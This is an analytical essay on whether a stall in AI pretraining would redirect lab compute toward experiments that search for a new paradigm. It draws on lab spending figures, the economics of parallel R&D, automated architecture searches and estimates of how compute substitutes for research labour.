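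Over the same period, R&D compute spending rose by $3 billion to $4 billion, depending on whether one uses the later records or the projection. With a smaller flagship run, most of the increase probably went to experiments in the broad sense, which fits the premise. It fits less well with the idea of a search for something new, because OpenAI already had its new method by September 2024, when it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, before the headlines about a stall. The experiments of 2025 were largely for scaling up reinforcement learning and applying it to more tasks.

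The history of o1 gives the argument some support. Mark Chen recalls in *OpenAI's Research Playbook* that the project was hard to get going because colleagues asked why they should try something else when pretraining followed by post-training was working so well. It took conviction from a few senior people, and then a lot of steering, to get the whole company behind it. A stall would remove that objection, but OpenAI found and backed the new method while the old one was still working, so a stall was evidently not necessary.

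### Pretraining in 2026

The pause did not last, as Bob McGrew, a former chief research officer of OpenAI, had predicted. In a post that Transformer quotes, he said pretraining would resume once reasoning reached the same slow returns. He argued that a lab spends its next dollar where it gains most, so money moves from pretraining to post-training until the cheap progress there runs out.

Epoch AI cites an estimate that labs could expand this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match pretraining after eight months, and tripling it would then take as much compute as tripling pretraining. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore expected such growth to last little more than a year, and GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

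Several signs from the following year point the same way. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said that scaling laws were "alive and well" and cited the company's Mythos model, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. In June 2026 Chen rejected the claim that pretraining is dead. He said that people had announced an end to scaling many times, and that each time better engineering or a new research insight had removed the obstacle. Tunguz (2025), in *The Scaling Wall Was A Mirage*, had drawn a similar conclusion from Google's Gemini 3. None of the three is neutral, since Rao and Chen represent companies that raise money on the promise of further scaling and Tunguz is a technology investor.

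OpenAI's use of its chips is better evidence. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, reported that the company had overcome its pretraining problems and was working on a much larger model code-named Doug. Their judgement isn't always reliable. The same article put Google's chance of leading again at zero, but Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first that October. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光* adds a claim by a pseudonymous X account that Doug would be OpenAI's largest pretraining project so far. It also reports the analysts' view that o1, o3 and GPT-5 were all built on base models from the time of GPT-4o. OpenAI has never confirmed this.

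In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the company's new model, Astra, was its first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5 was 40,000 to 100,000. Brockman declined to say whether Astra was a new pretraining run, and a lab could also use that many chips for reinforcement learning. The number shows that final runs are growing again, but not which training stage accounts for the growth.

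By the definition used here, OpenAI had a brief pretraining stall, because for about a year a larger pretraining run was not worth its cost compared with the alternatives. There is no good evidence that larger runs had stopped improving models. Not every lab paused. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, spent around $500 million training Grok 4, released in 2025, and pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, though reviewers didn't find it much better than smaller rivals.

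The episode is therefore weak evidence about the kind of stall the argument concerns. OpenAI slowed one method because it had a better one. A lab that ran out of gains from pretraining and saw no replacement would have a harder choice about how to use its chips.

### Reinforcement learning

If pretraining stalled again, reinforcement learning would be the obvious first use for the freed compute. Labs already know how to do it, and they can put almost any amount of compute into it as long as they have enough suitable tasks. A larger reinforcement learning run for a released model also counts as part of the final training run. A lab could therefore stop expanding pretraining, put all the compute it saved into post-training, and end up with the same share of compute in final runs and no more experiments than before.

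Reinforcement learning can also run on chips that a lab would otherwise use to serve customers. In an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*, Rao describes it as essentially inference inside a test environment with a reward. A model that generates text more efficiently is therefore cheaper both to serve and to train with reinforcement learning, so a lab has a reason to keep improving its current kind of model even if pretraining has stalled.

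### Serving customers

Customers want more compute than labs can supply. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026). *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) found that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies planned to invest almost $700 billion that year. The shortage raised the rental price of a GPU-hour by about 30%.

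This demand has probably moved far more compute than a stall would. On the figures Epoch AI uses, R&D would have received $12 billion in 2025, instead of about $8 billion, if it had kept its 2024 share of OpenAI's compute spending. The difference of nearly $4 billion is eight times the estimated cost of all the final runs for 2024. But if the Azure documents are right about inference in 2024, R&D's share was already below half that year and there was no such shift.

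Anthropic tries to protect research from this pressure. Rao said the company will not let compute for developing models fall below a certain level, even if it then has trouble serving customers. He didn't say what the level is. He justified the minimum by saying that better models bring very high returns, especially from business customers. That reasoning would hold during a pretraining stall only if the company still expected its research to produce better models by other means. The minimum also applies to model development as a whole, so Anthropic could meet it with one enormous reinforcement learning run and no search for new methods.

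Employees also compete with customers for compute. Rao estimated that Anthropic could earn billions of dollars more by selling the compute its employees use when they work with Claude. The company keeps that compute for employees because it speeds up research.

### Renting chips to a competitor

A lab can also rent its chips to another company. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, did this in May 2026. According to its stock market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, two data centres in Memphis. The total over three years is nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg Law, 2026), but either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. SpaceX has since rented capacity to Google too.

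Anthropic got all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the second site. Colossus 1 alone has almost half of the around 615,000 H100-equivalents that SpaceX's AI lab had used at the end of 2025. Anthropic's price would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent hour if it were paying only for Colossus 1, or $3.80 if the second site added another 150,000 H100-equivalents. Both prices are above the $1.50 to $3 that Epoch AI assumed for large labs in 2024.

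At such prices, a lab that uses its compute for a speculative experiment gives up a large and certain rental income. Transformer had described Colossus as probably the only single site large enough for a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but Anthropic wanted it for answering Claude's users. Techopedia reports that Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, announced that within days the company would be "ramping up Claude inference on Colossus".

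SpaceX said in its filing that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II at the time and had enough capacity for its own models and its tenants, according to *Anthropic is paying SpaceX $15 billion per year*. Because SpaceX was not retreating from pretraining, the case shows what a lab with spare chips may prefer to do, but not how it would respond to a stall.

Kan and colleagues think short contracts of this kind may give labs an advantage in research, because Meta and SpaceX can earn money from spare capacity now and take it back when their researchers need it. Google, by contrast, has sold large numbers of its own AI chips to Anthropic, a competitor, under long agreements. Kan and colleagues estimate that more than a fifth of the chips Google ships between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic.

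Renting out compute changes who decides how to use it but doesn't reduce the field's total. If a lab with few ideas rents its chips to a lab with many, the search for new methods may even benefit. In this case, though, the tenant needed the chips mainly to serve customers.

### Buying less

A lab that expects less from its next models could also order fewer chips. Rao said a company that buys too much compute goes out of business, while one that buys too little can't serve its customers or stay at the frontier. Anthropic therefore plans for a range of outcomes over the next one to two years and tries to make its contracts flexible.

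A small slowdown in capacity growth would cancel the gain in experiment compute from a stall. If final runs take OpenAI's estimated share of compute, ending them raises experiment compute by 10.6%. But if the stall also caused capacity to grow 3.6-fold over the next year instead of fourfold, experiments would end the year with no more compute than they would have without a stall, assuming the same split between R&D and customers.

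The cut would take time to have much effect. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, so chips stay in its fleet for several years, according to Epoch AI. In the first year of a stall, a lab would still be receiving chips it had ordered before the stall began. The second premise is most likely to hold during this period, because the lab has already committed to pay for the capacity and gains little by leaving it idle.

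Lenders and shareholders would influence later compute orders. Writing about Anthropic's expansion in August 2026, Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Institutions were willing to lend against the company's promise of long-term payments if established suppliers such as Google and Broadcom shared the risk. Such promises are credible while revenue keeps multiplying, but they would lose credibility if a stall made customers less willing to pay for the next model.

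Investors may also penalise heavy spending on compute before any stall. In April 2026 Axios cited a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened because it spent so freely on compute, while Anthropic had benefited from its restraint. But if existing models still attracted more customers than the labs could serve, labs might keep buying chips at the same pace after a stall and use the new ones for inference.

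### How managers divide the chips

Each lab would decide internally how to use the freed compute. At Anthropic, Rao said, every team describes what it would do with more compute, and they then discuss the likely return. The interviewer suggested giving a third each to training and research, to internal use, and to customers, but Rao gave no proportions. He stressed that the company can change the allocation on fairly short notice because it has spent years making its software work on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. A lab this flexible can quickly move idle training chips to research or, just as easily, to customers.

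OpenAI has been narrowing its range of projects because it has too little compute for everything there is to do, Brockman told Stratechery. It cancelled Sora, its video generator, because entertainment could not take priority over other work, though Brockman considered the technology amazing. He also said that a lot of compute goes into safety and alignment, but did not give an amount.

This is how a company that concentrates its chips behaves, and Chen describes research similarly. OpenAI has separate organisations for pretraining, reinforcement learning, and alignment and post-training. Each works on scaling its main method and on new ideas that might change how well that method scales. The high-level plan stays stable, but managers can change the resources for each part when they allocate compute.

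If pretraining stalled, that organisation would lose its strongest claim to large blocks of chips. Its managers could argue for experiments on new architectures or new ways of using data. The reinforcement learning managers, who would have recent results to show, could argue for a bigger version of what they already do. A wide parallel search would more likely depend on the flexible pools of compute that managers can spend on ideas outside the main projects, and OpenAI has not said how large those pools are.

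### Would experiments get the compute?

If pretraining stalled, labs would probably put some of the freed compute into experiments. The evidence supports the claim that they would run more experiments than they otherwise would, at least while chips they had already ordered kept arriving. It doesn't support the assumption that most of the freed compute would go to looking for a successor paradigm. In 2025 OpenAI mainly expanded a method it already had, and customer demand has grown since then.

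Still, the small percentages at the start of this section may understate what a determined lab could do, because they compare the freed compute with all experiments. The search for new methods is only part of those experiments, so a modest sum could enlarge it considerably. Going by its own spending labels, OpenAI spent at most about $2 billion on that search in 2024, and perhaps much less. The table below assumes that half of the freed compute goes to the search. The last column also includes half of the $1 billion assumed earlier for preparing larger runs.

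| Spending on the search before the stall | With half of the final runs ($0.24 billion) | With half of the preparation as well ($0.74 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 48% more | 148% more |
| $2 billion | 12% more | 37% more |

In the most favourable case, the search gets about two and a half times as much compute as before. This assumes that the lab stops its final runs entirely, was doing little exploration beforehand, and gives half of the savings to work that may not yield a product. Managers would be more likely to choose this if reinforcement learning had stalled too, because they would have no proven method to use the chips for. But they would also have less reason to expect better models soon, and customers would still be offering to pay for the same compute.

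## What running more experiments in parallel can achieve

Even if labs moved compute into a search for new methods, the argument still depends on its third premise, that running more experiments in parallel brings a successor paradigm sooner. Economists studied this question decades ago, when the US Air Force had to decide how many competing aircraft and missile designs to fund.

### Nelson's fighter aircraft

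In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson published a paper defending independent, competing research projects against the charge of waste. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, retells his main example. The Air Force wants a new fighter, and nobody knows which design will work. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and then finish a good one if there is one.

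| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| 2 at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| 3 at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| 4 at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |
| Up to 3, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

A second prototype saves more than it costs, because it cuts the chance of ending up with a poor design from 60% to 36%. Further prototypes save time but raise the cost. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three at once is the best choice.

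Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option in the last row, which is to build a second prototype only if the first is poor. This plan is the cheapest but also the slowest, so parallel work mostly saves time in this example.

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), a RAND Corporation memo, recommends parallel projects most strongly when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. A search for a successor paradigm clearly meets the first two conditions. It meets the third only if small tests can reveal a new method's value.

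### The chance of at least one success

If each of n independent projects succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, 100 projects have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and 200 have an 87% chance. A lab with enough compute for 100 such projects could run about 111 if its experiment compute grew by 10.6%, the increase calculated earlier for OpenAI. This would raise its chance of at least one success from 63% to 67%.

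Running more projects in parallel shortens the wait for a success by a larger percentage when success is rarer, although rarer successes still take far longer to reach. Suppose a lab runs one batch of projects after another until a project succeeds. If each project has a 1% chance of success, the lab needs an average of 1.58 batches of 100 or 1.15 batches of 200, so doubling the batch size shortens the wait by 27%. If the chance is 0.01%, it needs about 100 batches of 100 or 50 batches of 200, so doubling the batch size halves the wait.

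These figures assume that the projects fail for unrelated reasons. Projects at one lab often share an assumption, for example that the new method will still learn by predicting text. In every column of the table below, each project has a 1% overall chance of success. In the last two columns, every project fails if the shared assumption is false, and each has a 2% or 5% chance of success if it is true.

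| Projects | Independent | Shared assumption, 50% likely to be true | Shared assumption, 20% likely to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 20% |
| 200 | 87% | 49% | 20% |

If a lab's projects all depend on the same assumption, this hardly matters when there are only ten of them, but a second hundred would add almost nothing to the chance of a success. Varying the assumptions helps much more. If a lab divides 100 projects equally among five unrelated assumptions, each 20% likely to be true, instead of basing them all on one, its chance of at least one success rises from 20% to 50%.

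The atomic bomb project had this kind of variety. According to Scherer, the US authorities began with five ways of producing the bomb's nuclear material, each expected to cost about $100 million. The favourites changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuge separation was among the best prospects in December 1941, but it proved intractable and the authorities cancelled its plant less than a year later. If they had spent all the money on variants of the centrifuge, they would have had no material for a bomb.

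Duplication wastes effort even when an idea is good. Scherer simulated research as darts thrown at random at a board with 100 cells, each holding a different payoff that counts only once. About 36 of the first 100 throws landed on a cell already hit. By the same arithmetic, another 100 throws would reach only about 23 new cells.

A lab can keep a list of what it has tried, but competing labs don't share their lists. They are also likely to have many of the same ideas, because many possible approaches to a scientific problem are public knowledge, as *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* observes. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* finds that some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but that competing firms may duplicate too much. If every lab responded to a stall by trying the same few published ideas, the field's total number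 of experiments would greatly overstate how many different ideas it had tested.

### The size of the best result

Research results also differ in value, so a lab cares how good its best result is as well as whether anything works. If the value of ideas follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), very large values are extremely rare and the best result improves slowly as the lab tries more ideas. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values are rare but still likely enough to matter. The example below uses a Pareto distribution in which the smallest value is 1 and the chance that an idea is worth more than x is 1 ÷ x².

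| Ideas tried | Normal: expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Heavy-tailed: expected best, as a multiple of the smallest value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 56 |

If results are normally distributed, going from 10 ideas to 100 raises the expected best result by one standard deviation, and going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by another 0.7. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, each tenfold increase in ideas roughly triples the expected best result. For a lab that starts with 100 ideas, 10.6% more ideas would raise the expected best result by about 1.5% in the normal case and 5% in the heavy-tailed case.

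The heavy-tailed distribution probably fits paradigm changes better. Most new AI ideas fail, while a very few, such as the transformer, change the whole field. Profits from commercial innovation are similarly concentrated. Scherer reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of profits in the samples studied. Refinements of an existing method look closer to the normal distribution. Wang and colleagues' tuning runs, for example, all ended with nearly the same loss.

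There is little evidence that the value of AI research ideas has a heavy tail, with a few ideas worth far more than the rest. Profits are an imperfect measure of technical merit because they also depend on markets. There have been too few paradigm changes to estimate how quickly the tail falls off, and nobody has counted the failed attempts. Even if the tail is heavy, a lab gains from a rare, very valuable idea only if it recognises the idea in a test it can afford, and the ranking of ideas in small tests can reverse at larger scale.

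### Steps that have to wait

Some experiments make sense only after others have finished. Suppose a discovery requires five advances, each building on the last, and each experiment takes a month and has a 1% chance of producing the next advance. With 10 experiments at a time, the discovery takes 52 months on average. With 100 it takes 7.9 months, with 200 it takes 5.8, and with 1,000 it takes 5.0. Running more in parallel can't bring it below five months. A lab could instead use extra chips to finish each experiment faster, but people would still need time to understand one result and plan the next test.

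Waiting can be worthwhile even if researchers learn nothing from their failures. Scherer calculated the most profitable plan for projects that cost $1,000 each, have a 1% chance of success and, if one succeeds, bring in $25,000 a year. If all the projects have to run in the first year, the best plan is to run 108, which gives a 66% chance that at least one will succeed. If the work can extend over two years, the best plan allows for up to 174 projects and raises that chance to 83%. The two-year plan is also substantially more profitable, because an early success makes the second year's projects unnecessary, but development takes an average of 1.4 years instead of one.

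When researchers learn from failures, the case for running experiments one after another is even stronger. But a lab whose pretraining progress had stalled would be in a hurry, so it could reasonably accept more waste than a lab whose current method still worked.

### Many small tests or a few large ones

A lab with a fixed budget can test many ideas briefly or a few thoroughly. Successive halving, mentioned earlier, gives every round the same total compute, so the candidates that survive each cut get longer tests. An example in *Hyperband*, by Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), keeps the best third in each round instead of the best half:

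| Round | Candidates | Compute for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 unit | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 units | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 units | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 units | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 units | 81 |

The schedule with 81 candidates uses 405 units in total, enough to test five candidates at 81 units each instead. Suppose one idea in 50 is a breakthrough, and its advantage shows after a single unit. The schedule then finds a breakthrough 81% of the time, which is the chance that the 81 candidates include at least one. Testing five candidates at 81 units each finds one only 10% of the time.

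If a breakthrough looks like any other idea until it has had 27 units, the first three cuts are effectively random, and it has only a 6% chance of being among the three candidates in round 4. Testing five candidates fully still succeeds 10% of the time. If the breakthrough performs worse than average at first, successive halving is even less likely to find it.

A lab rarely knows in advance which of these cases it faces. Hyperband therefore runs several schedules, ranging from many candidates with brief tests to a few candidates with full ones. The five schedules in this example start with 81, 27, 9, 6 and 5 candidates and use 1,701 units in total. This is about four times as much as the first schedule uses alone, but it makes the lab less likely to discard every slow starter.

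Li and colleagues tested the method by tuning the hyperparameters of small neural networks. On two of three image datasets, it was at least five times as fast as the best competing method. On the third, a competing method that also stopped weak runs early did better. When they tuned a network that reads handwritten digits, the schedule that started with 27 candidates beat those that started with the most and the fewest.

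These searches looked for better settings of a known kind of model, and the researchers could choose a sensible size for the largest test. With a new paradigm, nobody knows how large a test has to be before the method's advantage appears. Hyperband has a version for cases where the maximum test size is unknown, which keeps doubling the budget, but it was slower than ordinary Hyperband in the researchers' experiment.

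### Automated searches for architectures

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a program that proposes and tests ideas with little human help. It ran a wide search for better forms of linear attention. In standard attention, a model compares every token with every other, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size instead, so computation grows only in proportion to the length.

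Language models proposed each architecture, wrote the code and analysed the results. The system trained 1,773 candidates with 20 million parameters each, which took about 10,000 GPU-hours. Of these candidates, 1,350 beat the starting design, DeltaNet. The team retested about 150 at 340 million parameters and five at 1.3 billion. The whole project used about 20,000 GPU-hours, or about $40,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

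The best finalist scored 0.97 percentage points higher than DeltaNet on average across 14 tests, while Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, scored 0.34 points higher. The five finalists averaged a gain of 0.56 points, a fairer figure because it doesn't depend on picking the winner afterwards. The finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory.

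Xu and colleagues found that the number of winning designs grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments, and concluded that more compute reliably brings more discoveries. But they counted designs that passed a fixed standard, and that count keeps rising with every batch of experiments even if the best design has stopped improving. A language model that classified the origins of the designs' ideas labelled about 10% of them as original, and 7% of those in the 105 best designs. It traced the rest to published papers or the system's earlier experiments.

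A search from October 2026 tested far fewer candidates, but at a larger scale. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 16 AI agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that evaluated 63 candidates at 150 million parameters. By the 6 × N × D rule, training the candidates took about 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, four times as much as the first stage of ASI-Arch. The agents' own inference used additional compute. At 1.3 billion parameters, the winner beat the team's starting design in every category of test. Its average score for common-sense reasoning was 54.5%, compared with 52.7% for the starting design and 53.9% for the best of the other designs tested.

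The team also tested the value of variety by giving each agent a written profile of a different scientific field, such as signal filtering or dynamical systems. With these profiles, the best design scored 1.04 on a scale where the starting design scores 0. Without them, the search reached its best score, 0.54, at iteration 22 of 80. This fits the prediction from the calculation with a shared assumption, but each version ran only once, so some of the difference may be luck.

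The winning design also depended on a sequence of steps. Four agents contributed to it in turn, and one of them got the final idea from a change that had made some results worse. Up to eight agents could work at once, but Liu and colleagues made them propose ideas one at a time to avoid repetition.

### A machine-discovered learning rule

Google DeepMind automated the search for a reinforcement learning rule, the procedure that turns an agent's experience into changes to its network. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) summarises the work, which appeared in Nature. The rule was a second neural network instead of a set of equations. Many agents played different games and learned using this shared rule, and the system adjusted the rule so that the agents would learn better.

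The system kept adjusting a single rule, so there is no count of candidates. The agents ran in parallel, but each adjustment built on the last. The version discovered on 103 games and other environments took 2,048 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours, according to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026).

The discovered rule matched or beat the best human-designed rules on several benchmarks, including games that weren't used to discover it, and it improved as the researchers added more varied environments. When Gaspard tested it on six tasks with much smaller agents and less training, it beat DQN, a standard method from 2015, on only two, though this is a weak test of a rule built for larger agents. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), it is still an open question how such a rule performs when an agent's teammate is also learning.

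Gaspard also tried to discover a rule with little compute, using about 616 GPU-hours and randomly generated games. The resulting rule performed better than its untrained starting point but worse than DQN on all six tasks.

### AlphaEvolve and its critics

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that searches for better computer programs. A language model rewrites some of the best programs found so far, an automatic evaluator scores the new versions, and the scores determine which programs the model works from next. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the rewriting can run in parallel, but each generation still starts from earlier ones. One of the system's best-known results, a faster way to multiply small matrices, took 15 successive changes to the program.

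AlphaEvolve sped up one important calculation in Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. On a run as expensive as GPT-4.5's, a 1% saving would be worth about $4 million. AlphaEvolve also recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute through better scheduling, and it improved on the best known solution for about a fifth of more than 50 mathematical problems. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported further improvements to chip design, databases and data storage. In one case, the system did in two days what had previously taken people months. Neither announcement gives the number of programs tried or the compute used, so we can't tell how much search each gain required.

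Such systems may not need their elaborate selection process. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared two much simpler methods with ShinkaEvolve, a similar system whose code is public, spending $20 per problem on each. Asking a language model for many independent programs and keeping the best did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems. Asking in several rounds, with some earlier programs as examples, did at least as well on six.

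Searching over many candidates can also pick a winner that scored well by chance. If 100 candidates are equally good and random error in their scores has a standard deviation of one point, the top candidate will look about 2.5 points better than it is. When Gideoni and colleagues searched for better ways to have a model answer competition mathematics questions, the accuracy of every automated search's winner fell by more than 10% on new questions. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer worked better. Retesting the most promising candidates more thoroughly fixed much of the problem, but it used compute that could have gone to testing more candidates.

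### Better versions of existing methods

None of these searches found a successor paradigm. ASI-Arch and the team of 16 agents improved a known type of attention, and AlphaEvolve mostly made existing systems more efficient. The discovered learning rule is the most radical result because it replaced rules that people had always designed by hand, but it still trains agents by reinforcement learning. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) extended automated search from architectures to training data and training algorithms, which are also parts of the current method.

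The searches were small by the standards of a frontier lab. About $240 million, half of what OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024, would pay for 6,000 projects the size of ASI-Arch. But 6,000 searches that start from the same design and use the same score would share most of their assumptions. The choice of score alone can change what a search finds. When Liu and colleagues scored designs only on how well they predicted text, the winning design did better on one of the two prediction tests and worse on everything else they measured.

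A search for a successor paradigm would also have to vary the starting point and the score, both of which people chose in these projects. Gideoni and colleagues measured how much that choice can matter. On one mathematical problem, where a lower number is better, AlphaEvolve and all the methods they tested improved the best known result from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, every method they ran reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget, an improvement about 20 times as large.

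## Whether compute or research labour limits discovery

More chips speed up discovery only if people or AI agents can come up with ideas worth testing, write the code for each test and work out what the results mean. If a lab is already short of this research labour, it will mostly use the compute freed by a pretraining stall to run extra tests of weaker ideas.

### How the two inputs combine

A production function is a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. The usual one in this debate is:

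F(K, L) = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is the compute that runs experiments, and L is research labour. The weight γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed supply of either one limits output however much the other grows. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and a lab can make progress with only one of them. If σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), and output can grow without limit even if one input is fixed, but a lab must have some of both.

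Suppose compute and labour both start at 1 with equal weights (γ = 0.5), and only compute grows. The table shows the resulting research effort, which also starts at 1.

| Elasticity | 10.6% more compute | 10 times the compute | 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 4.3 | 266 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of compute can more than double research effort. But the elasticity hardly matters for a 10.6% increase in compute, which is the most that OpenAI's experiments could have gained in 2024 if the company had ended all final runs. Research effort rises by about 5% in every row. The gain depends much more on the weight γ, and would be about 2% if γ were 0.2 and 8% if it were 0.8.

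More research effort need not speed up progress by the same percentage. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put F into a second formula:

speed of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the lab's algorithms and θ is a constant for overall productivity. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for the duplication and waiting that come with parallel work. If λ is 0.7, for example, 5% more effort would speed up progress by about 3.5%.

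### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether AI could rapidly improve its own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, which depends heavily on σ. They estimated it from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If a lab always buys the cheapest mix of inputs that gets its research done, then:

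ln(K ÷ H) = constant + σ × ln(w ÷ r)

H is the number of employees, w is their average pay and r is the price of a unit of compute. The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which suggests that compute and labour are strong substitutes. At that value, labs use about six times as much compute per employee when pay doubles relative to the price of compute.

The second version of the model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the lab's largest models. The number of these experiments is E = x × K ÷ T, where T is the lab's training compute for the year and x allows for learning from smaller tests. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, x is 1,000. With E in place of K, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of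 zero would mean that labs need experiments and people in fixed proportions.

The two versions give different results because one uses the price of an operation and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Over the decade, the price of an operation fell sharply relative to pay, and labs spent a growing share of their research money on compute. Spending a larger share on an input as it gets cheaper means that labs were substituting compute for labour. But training runs grew faster than chip prices fell, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to pay. If labs spent a growing share on experiments even as their price rose, they probably couldn't replace them with labour.

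The data on research compute matter most, but they are weak because Whitfill and Wu inferred them from training compute. They added up the training compute of each lab's known models and assumed that research compute was a third of that total for every company and year. The ratio comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which reportedly included $1 billion for research and $3 billion for training. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's experiments cost over nine times as much as its final runs that year. By that estimate, the assumed ratio is too low by a factor of nearly 30 in dollar terms.

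The constant in the equation would absorb an error of constant size, but a ratio that changed over the decade would bias both estimates, and the second is especially vulnerable. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and training compute appears on both sides of the equation. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong" for that reason.

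They also describe their results as similar under every check they tried. The second estimate stayed near or below zero. The first ranged from 1.5 to 2.8 in most checks but fell to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, when they calculated the price of compute differently. The study therefore doesn't settle the value of σ. Its more useful result is that the answer depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones.

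### Davidson's case against a low ceiling

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, argues that compute limits progress less than standard economics suggests. He was answering a post by Epoch AI, which had pointed to an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. With equal weights and fixed compute, unlimited research labour could then speed up progress only about sixfold. The ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity:

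| Elasticity | Highest possible speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | no ceiling |

If compute and research labour have equal weights in the formula, the same ceilings apply to a lab with unlimited compute and a fixed research staff.

Davidson doubts that estimates from other industries apply to AI research, because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while AI could raise research labour by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Long-run estimates are also closer to 1, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise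 production around whichever input is plentiful. These are good reasons to distrust a figure of 0.7, but the true figure could be lower as well as higher. Reorganisation also takes time, unless AI researchers work as fast as Davidson imagines.

Davidson also argues that labs need experiments, not compute as such. An algorithm that is twice as efficient lets a lab run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that better algorithms also make the largest models more capable, so the number of experiments near the frontier stays the same. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen for a decade, yet algorithms have kept improving.

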